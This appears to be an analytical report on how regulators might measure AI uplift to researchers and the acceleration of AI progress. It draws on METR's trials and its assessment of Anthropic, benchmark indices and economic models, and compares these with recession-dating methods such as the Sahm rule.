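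METR values the day by multiplying the number of documents by the number of changes and taking the square root, so extra changes are worth less if the number of documents doesn't grow too. Suppose also that the engineer's project used to take 20 days, half of them spent waiting for experiments to run.

| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 10 hours ÷ 6 hours | 1.7 |
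| How much more value does a day produce? | √(5 × 5) ÷ √(5 × 1) | 2.2 |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 30 hours ÷ 10 hours | 3 |
| How much faster does the project move? | 20 days ÷ 14.5 days | 1.4 |

The project speeds up least because AI shortens the ten days of work to 4.5 but doesn't shorten the ten days of waiting.

An engineer who reports working three times as fast with AI may be right, even if the company gets only 2.2 times as much value from the day. The engineer made four extra program changes that would have taken 20 hours by hand and would not have seemed worth that time. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives a general rule that the uplift in value lies between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. The rule assumes that people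 choose their work to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each part of it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a company's *serial* uplift from AI as how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to do equally well without AI. *Parallel* uplift is how many times as many people the company would need. A parallel uplift of 4 is worth much less than a serial uplift of 4, because extra people can't start a step until the steps it depends on are finished.

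### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, people do randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. Early trials found productivity gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites one in which programmers building a small web server were 55.8% more productive with AI. In three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, those using AI completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

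METR's 2025 trial was a harder test because its 16 participants were experienced open-source developers working on software they knew well. From February to June, their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date, since it concerns tools from early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant because staff surveys ask people for the same kind of estimate.

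METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. In February, METR (2026) explained why it considered the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

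A trial can miss most of the effect if developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, which is 38% of the total time. If the developer withholds those four, the trial records a saving of only 6 hours out of 60, or 10%.

AI agents also made the time records less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to report how long the original task had taken. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but could not tell by how much.

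Even an accurate figure for individual tasks could overstate the gain to a project. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, individuals were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than individual output.

### Estimates from transcripts

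METR also tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. It collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. By this measure, AI cut the time by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

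METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. In most of the 34 cases it checked, the AI model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI was higher than a person's. Staff also did work they would have skipped without AI. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in the sample METR checked.

The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. In METR's example, someone spends four hours on coding that would take 16 hours without AI, and another four hours in meetings. The whole day's work would take 20 hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. But this measures the speedup on the tasks the person does now, with AI. If they split their day the same way before AI, that earlier day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

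The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. A trial in which people do one task at a time would miss any real gain from running several agents at once.

### Asking the staff

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x on three questions about value. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

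There are reasons to doubt the size of the gains reported in these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgments in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

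The rise from 1.3 to 2 may be more reliable than either number, because someone who always exaggerates by the same proportion still gets the ratio right. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and METR's trial, with a different group of people, measured a slowdown in 2025.

Anthropic's surveys cover the people regulators most want to know about, and they have caused the sharpest dispute. In an early survey, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. A few very high answers must have pulled up the mean. In the March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview, the median was 4.

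Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the question, the time people spent on it, or how much the company believed the answer. If the serial uplift were 4, Redwood would have cut its median forecast for the automation of coding from about four years to 1.3 years. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for the uplift was about 1.55, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats 4 as probably too high.

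METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were comparing how long their current tasks take with and without AI, which gives the highest figure. In METR's survey, the answers on value were between about half and two-thirds of the answer on speed. Applying those proportions to Anthropic's figure of 4 gives roughly 1.9 to 2.7. The conversion is rough because the two groups of people are different, but it shows that the wording of the question could account for much of the dispute.

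The sceptics may have been too cautious about the overall effect. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR found in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This does not show that the figure of 4 was right, because the pace of progress also depends on computing power and the models had improved since March.

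METR (2026) criticized the framing of an earlier Anthropic survey. To improve surveys, it now recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people doing the work.

### Inferring uplift from code

Thomas Kwa of METR avoids asking anyone for an estimate. He starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day. In the simplest economic model he uses,

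*uplift = Mᵝ*

where *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding.

It also assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low for left and right shoes and high for butter and margarine. Kwa tried a range of values:

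| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (moderate) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (high) | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if coding had become extremely fast. That would leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

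The result depends much more on *β*, which Kwa set at 50% because that was roughly the median answer from people he asked. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 when *β* is 30% and 4.3 when it is 70%. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, the uplift falls below 2.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that unnecessarily long code explains most of the growth in output. Output was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since. His best estimate is an uplift of about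 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6.

Commenters on the argument questioned the assumption that staff divide their time in the way that best advances research. Kwa infers from the large amount of new code that it must be fairly valuable, but a sceptic could infer that staff are spending too much time on code. Much of the code may also be for products such as Claude Code, which can be good for business without advancing research. Anthropic could resolve part of this disagreement by publishing how researchers spend their time and how much of the new code they use in research.

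### How soon each method gives a result

All these methods give results later than tests do, but they differ in how much later and in how they estimate what people would have done without AI.

| Method | Time to a result | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Weeks for a company's own poll, about three months for METR's survey | People's guesses |
| Code output | Weeks, if the company keeps the records | Output before AI |
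| Transcripts | A month of records, plus the analysis | An AI model's estimates |
| Randomized trial | About five or six months | Tasks done without AI |

An evaluator can also combine several kinds of evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's autumn review of Anthropic took 11 weeks and drew on staff surveys, staffing data and about 15 interviews.

In the Heron example, internal use begins in March. A staff survey finished in May would reach the regulator in October, after the same five-month lag for determination and disclosure, leaving four months of warning. A six-month trial started in March would face the same lag and reach the regulator in February, when the doubling is already happening.

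Working habits can change a good deal during a six-month trial. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing the AI system of that name, tracked 22 people over four weeks in August and September. The median number of actions agents took per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5. A result from the start of a six-month trial may therefore reflect a way of working that staff have since abandoned.

### Why the control group disappears

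The more AI helps, the more it costs to have people work without it. Suppose a trial's control group has 400 tasks that would each take two hours with AI. If AI doubles people's speed, the control group needs 1,600 hours of work. If AI makes them ten times as fast, it needs 8,000 hours, which would cost $1.2 million at METR's original rate of $150 an hour. A company in a close race also loses months of research if its best staff spend their time working without AI for the trial.

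Of the 739 tasks in *Atria Dawn* for which staff gave a clear answer, 713 involved AI. Staff rated some tasks as infeasible without AI. These tasks have no completion time without AI to compare against, so the time saved on them has no finite value.

Companies can instead compare employees' current output with their past output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people avoids mistaking the effect of hiring better staff for the effect of AI. But the models and the company's working methods may have improved over the same months, and more output does not necessarily mean more valuable research. Past output also becomes a less useful baseline as jobs change. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour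 an employee worked, and staff were spending time building tools to monitor the agents.

METR has considered several ways to fix the trials. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop participants from holding back tasks where AI helps most, although the assigned tasks might not resemble their real work. METR could also have each person work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

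A company could also compare each new model with the one before it, which staff would probably accept more readily than working with no AI at all. Multiplying the measured speedups would give a rough total speedup over several generations, but the errors would compound. If each of four comparisons were 10% too high, the total would be 46% too high.

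## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

A regulator can't work out the pace of AI progress from researcher uplift alone, because progress also depends on computing power and on how hard new ideas are to find. The *acceleration factor* measures a change in pace directly, as the current rate of progress divided by a stated earlier rate. This measurement is only available late, because developers must finish several models at the new rate before anyone can measure it.

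### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Models score near zero on it for a while, improve quickly and then level off near the top, so scores speed up and slow down even if the underlying progress is steady. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. According to Todd, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a similar index of math tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

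*P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, 150.

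Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI, and includes unreleased models. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ, but his best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced math. In the spring of 2026, by outside estimates, Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he thinks coding agents matter more for automating research.

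He had also heard that Anthropic set its scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would distort comparisons with other companies' models but not the acceleration factor, because stretching the scale changes the old and new rates by the same proportion.

### Which rates to compare

To get the factor, analysts choose a date for the break, fit a straight line to the scores on each side and divide the slopes:

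*acceleration factor = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it.*

The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated it for two dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, mostly because of the jump to a single model, Mythos Preview.

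Progress may also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to early models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate. The fourth measure, which tested models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly covered programming and math, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

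The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, that the industry's best scores had already started rising about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI's models caused that change, and Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025. Anthropic's current pace therefore looks like a large acceleration relative to its own past, but a smaller one relative to the pace OpenAI had already set. If a company now gains 30 points a year, it has sped up by a factor of 2 against a baseline of 15 points a year, but by 1.5 against a baseline of 20. A policy trigger defined as "twice as fast" needs to specify the baseline.

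### How many releases it takes

Suppose a company releases *k* models at equal intervals of *d* years after its progress speeds up. Each score misses the new trend line by a random error, typically of *σ* points. The standard error of the fitted slope, which is the typical size of its own error, is

*standard error = σ ÷ (d × √(k(k² − 1)/12)).*

The square root measures how widely the release dates spread around their average. With five releases, the dates are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 intervals from the middle one. The squares of these numbers add up to 10, which equals *k(k² − 1)/12* for *k* = 5. The spread grows faster than the number of releases, so each additional model helps a lot.

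Suppose the old slope is 15 points a year, which analysts know exactly, and it doubles to 30. A new model comes out every two months, and the noise is 3 points per model. A common test is whether the increase of 15 points a year is larger than two standard errors.

| Releases at the new pace | Months since the first | Standard error (points a year) | Two standard errors | Is 15 larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
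| 2 | 2 | 25.5 | 50.9 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 25.5 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 16.1 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 11.4 | Yes |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 8.6 | Yes |

The doubling passes the test only at the fifth release, eight months after the first. Even then, random errors would hide it about one time in four. Heron's analysts needed only six months, which is what the formula gives if the noise is slightly lower, at 2.7 points.

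Other assumptions give quite different delays:

| Case | Release that passes the test | Months since the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pace triples | 3rd | 4 |
| Pace doubles, with half the noise | 3rd | 4 |
| Pace doubles, with monthly releases | 7th | 6 |
| Pace doubles (the case above) | 5th | 8 |
| Pace rises 1.5 times | 7th | 12 |
| Pace rises 1.3 times | 10th | 18 |

Small accelerations take the longest to confirm, which makes it hard for a regulator to catch a speed-up while it is still small. More frequent releases help less than one might expect, because the models have less time to move away from the old trend. A company can also score unfinished versions of a model, but these share many of the finished model's quirks, so they aren't independent evidence.

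In practice, nobody knows the old slope exactly. If analysts had estimated it from ten earlier releases with the same spacing and noise, the fifth new release would still be enough. With five earlier releases, they would need a sixth new one, which adds two months.

The first model at the new pace also appears some time after research has sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) guesses that advances in pretraining, the long first stage of training, take three to six months to show up in models. Adding this to the eight months gives a delay of 11 to 14 months between faster research and a reliable measurement. At the current pace, time horizons would become about 8 to 15 times as long in that period.

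### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far to measure an acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, internal models' scores and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

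Anthropic could turn down METR's requests, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

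The main public evidence is Anthropic's index. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) give these results:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
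| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The baseline for the overall judgment is March 2024 to October 2025. A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made progress nearly twice as fast as it did in that period.

The confidence interval is about as wide as one would expect. In the illustrative case above, a year of releases would narrow the estimate of a true doubling to between about 1.5 and 2.5. The choice of analysis adds uncertainty, since one reasonable version gives 1.1, barely an acceleration. METR's greater confidence comes partly from the redacted evidence, which readers can't check.

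METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warns that its estimate might be too high because of tuning to benchmarks or Anthropic's slow earlier growth, and that the index may not reflect progress on less well-defined work.

The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time step and that the slope had otherwise not changed, but that this argument no longer works once the newest internal models are included. A regulator with only public data would therefore have had a much weaker case for acceleration.

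dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways with the help of an AI model. Allowing for both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards lowered the factor to 1.63. Assuming that the slope changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. dprkay's tentative conclusion was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. These are one person's fits to a published graph, but they illustrate how a straight line through a changing pace can hide when the change happened.

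METR's estimate came 13 months after the break it measured. Anthropic had calculated a similar factor in April, but the calculation relied heavily on Mythos Preview, and Todd thought at the time that a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more plausible explanation than AI's help with research. Two later Anthropic system cards gave estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. A regulator who had acted in April would have been right about the size of the change, but the evidence could easily have been misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

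### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast as before. Using the measured speedup of 1.9 instead of a doubling gives about 1.7.

To estimate AI's share of an acceleration, an evaluator has to rule out other causes. Computing power and staff were already growing under the old trend, so they explain an acceleration only if they started to grow faster. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not, but this does not rule out the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli had argued explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring is another possible cause. As dprkay notes, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report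 mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

One-off advances are harder to rule out. With only a few models, a single jump from one very large training run or a better training method looks much like a faster trend. Todd suspected that Mythos came from such a run because it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. In April, after interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research.

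nostalgebraist proposes a method that changed the slope lastingly. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's break looks similar, so it may simply be the same method arriving a year later. If AI's help had added a second doubling to the first, the industry's best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up about twofold, once.

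This explanation fits METR's account of how the acceleration began, since METR also thinks non-AI factors contributed in late 2025. But METR believes AI has since become the main cause of the continued fast progress, for reasons that are largely redacted. Future models could help settle whether it has. If Anthropic was only catching up, its scores should keep rising along the new line. If AI is driving the speed-up, the line should get steeper as the agents improve, and other companies with equally good agents should speed up too. Based on the figures above, this test would take most of a year.

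Some of AI's effect on AI progress may not have appeared yet. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply only between February and August. If new research takes three to six months to reach models, much of the benefit from that rise would appear only in models finished after METR's review. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on its own.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

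In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labor. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first concerns algorithms. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers increase the efficiency by finding what Anthropic has called *compute multipliers*, improvements worth as much as a given increase in computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from these multipliers. To reach an acceleration factor *A*, their growth has to speed up by

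*m = 1 + (A − 1)/w*

where *w* is the share of the old progress that came from multipliers. For a doubling of overall progress, *m* is 3 if they accounted for half of it and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from multipliers to labor. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone speeds up research by less than the same factor. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

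*speed of research = labor^α × experiment computing^(1−α)*

The weight *α* measures how much labor matters. Cotra weights labor and experiment computing equally, so *α* is one half. If experiment computing stays the same, labor has to speed up by a factor of *m*², which is 4 when *m* is 2 and 9 when *m* is 3.

The result depends heavily on the weight:

| Labor's weight (*α*) | Labor speed-up if *m* = 2 | If *m* = 2.5 | If *m* = 3 |
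|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Kwa (2026) uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power, and concludes that doubling progress takes an uplift of 3.52. He applies the formula directly to overall progress, which skips Cotra's first step. With that step included, the required uplift is 5.3 to 7.4 for the same weights. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold increase in labor productivity speeds up progress about 1.2-fold, which implies that doubling progress takes an uplift of roughly 6. Anthropic's estimate, made in April, is much higher: about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, or around 40. The table gives a similar number when labor's weight is 0.3 and multipliers have to grow three times as fast.

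The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two are poor substitutes, there may be a limit to how much extra labor can speed up research. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, faster researchers could at most double the pace of research. Multipliers could then grow 2.5 times as fast only with more computing power for experiments.

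Cotra thinks the uplift today must be higher than her range of 4 to 9, perhaps about 10. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep progress at the new pace. She notes that her figure is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls. This agreement is weak support for her estimate, because METR gave the polls little weight and staff had probably overstated their gains before.

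Errors in the acceleration factor have an even larger effect. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, equal weights give a labor speed-up of about 4.8 to 6.8. If the true factor is 1.4, the figure from all developers' models, the same calculation gives 2.2 to 2.7, close to Kwa's spring estimate of 2.5 from coding agents. Much of the apparent conflict between the uplift estimates and METR's assessment may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

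Kwa points out that a trigger counting only AI's contribution would miss the speedup from computing power, which is tripling every year. By his formula, if computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, though some of that would only make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI's own contribution would be a factor of two, so a trigger set at an AI-caused doubling would only just have gone off.

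## Early signals and real-time estimates in economics and epidemiology

AI progress may accelerate for about a year before anyone can measure the change reliably. Economists face a similar delay with recessions, and epidemiologists with outbreaks. In both fields, governments want to act early, but the data arrive late and in pieces, and statisticians keep revising them. Both fields have developed methods for estimating current conditions from incomplete data, and some of these could work for AI research.

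### Leading, coincident and lagging series

Economists classify monthly statistics by whether they turn before, with, or after the economy as a whole. Building permits are a leading series, because builders need a permit before they can start work. Payroll employment is a coincident series, which usually rises and falls with the economy. The average length of unemployment is a lagging series, because employers tend to hire the long-term unemployed last.

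The same economic indicator can lead the business cycle at one turning point and lag it at another. US unemployment reached a low of 4.4% in May 2007, seven months before the economy peaked, but it kept rising for 15 months after an earlier recession ended in March 1991. Both examples come from *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization whose committee of economists dates US recessions. An indicator that helps a government decide when to start emergency measures may therefore be a poor guide to when to end them.

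Recessions start in different ways, so any single leading series is likely to miss some of them. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten in its Leading Economic Index, including building permits, share prices, factory orders and working hours. In simplified form,

*change in index = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀*

where *c* is a component's change that month and *w* is its weight. The more a component usually moves, the smaller its weight. Share prices jump around far more than working hours, and with equal weights they would dominate the index.

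### Dating a recession

NBER defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its committee studies six monthly series, including employment, income and industrial production, and has no fixed formula for weighting them. It waits until later revisions to the data are unlikely to change its answer. On 1 December 2008, almost a year into the recession, it announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007.

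NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) reported mixed evidence. The estimates then available showed gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, rising slightly in both of the first two quarters of 2008, but national income, which should in principle equal GDP, had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. Payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007, and the committee relied mainly on such monthly figures.

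Since 1980 the committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak, and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough, the low point from which the economy recovers. The recessions that followed the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 were over before the committee announced that they had begun. With this delay, NBER has not had to change any date the committee has announced since its creation in 1978.

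Congress approved stimulus payments in February 2008, more than nine months before the committee announced the recession. METR's assessment of Anthropic resembles recession dating, since the evaluators weighed several kinds of evidence without a fixed formula and published their estimate 13 months after the break they measured. A regulator could use such an assessment to confirm an acceleration, but would need a quicker signal to start acting.

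### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, an economist who worked at the US Federal Reserve, designed a quicker signal for recessions and attached a response to it. Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the government send people money automatically once unemployment had risen by a set amount. If *U* is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, the rule triggers when

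*U − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.*

US unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, so the rule triggered.

The rule uses a change in unemployment instead of a fixed level because the normal level shifts over the decades. Averaging over three months keeps one odd survey result from triggering the rule, but it also delays the trigger. If unemployment jumped by 0.6 points in one month and stayed there, the average would be up 0.2 points that month, 0.4 the next and 0.6 the month after, so the rule would trigger two months after the jump.

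Sahm tested the rule on the unemployment figures that policymakers had at the time of each recession. It would have triggered well before NBER's announcements:

| Economy peaked | Rule triggered | NBER announced the peak | Head start over NBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | April 1980 | June 1980 | 2 months |
| July 1981 | November 1981 | January 1982 | 2 months |
| July 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 | 5 months |
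| March 2001 | June 2001 | November 2001 | 5 months |
| December 2007 | April 2008 | December 2008 | 8 months |

In every case the recession had already begun, so the rule confirms recessions quickly but does not predict them. It works, as Sahm explained to Krugman (2025) in *An Interview With Claudia Sahm*, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads to more layoffs. A modest rise in unemployment therefore usually becomes a large one.

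Analysts disagree about how many false alarms the rule has produced. Sahm counted one before 2019, in 1959, and a recession followed it six months later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the rule had triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. But it also counted early signals in 1959 and 1969, and one in November 1976 with no recession. Sahm used unemployment rates as the government first published them, which may explain part of the difference.

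The July 2024 signal was false, as no recession followed. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists February 2020 as the latest business-cycle peak, and the reading was back to 0.00 in September 2026, according to Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. Shortly before the signal, when the reading stood at 0.43, Sahm had warned that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labor market, as Fortune (2024) reported. Immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had changed the supply of workers, and when more people look for work, unemployment can rise even while employment grows. But the Congressional Research Service traced only about a third of the year's increase in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labor force, and almost two-thirds to people who had lost their jobs.

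In January 2026, when the reading was 0.35, Sahm advised policymakers not to rely too heavily on the rule. Her reason, according to Pringle (2026) in *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’*, was that the labor market no longer followed its usual pattern. Companies were hiring few people but also laying off few.

A trigger based on the share of a company's research tasks that AI leads could fail in a similar way. The company could set it off by giving AI many small projects that it would never have given to people, even if its important research moved no faster.

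### Nowcasts and revised data

Nowcasting means estimating the present value of something whose official figure arrives late. A nowcast of this quarter's GDP starts as a forecast and changes whenever a related figure comes out, such as retail sales. Only the unexpected part of the new figure moves the estimate:

*new estimate = old estimate + weight × (published figure − expected figure).*

Suppose a model predicts 2.0% growth and a 0.4% rise in retail sales, but sales rise by only 0.1%. If each point of surprise in sales has usually gone with 1.5 points of surprise in growth, the new growth estimate is 2.0 + 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.4) = 1.55%. If sales had risen by 0.4% as predicted, the estimate would have stayed at 2.0%, but the forecaster would have had more reason to trust it.

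Agencies publish statistics on different days, so at any moment some series are more up to date than others. Economists call this the ragged edge. The formula handles it by using each figure as it arrives and giving unreliable figures small weights.

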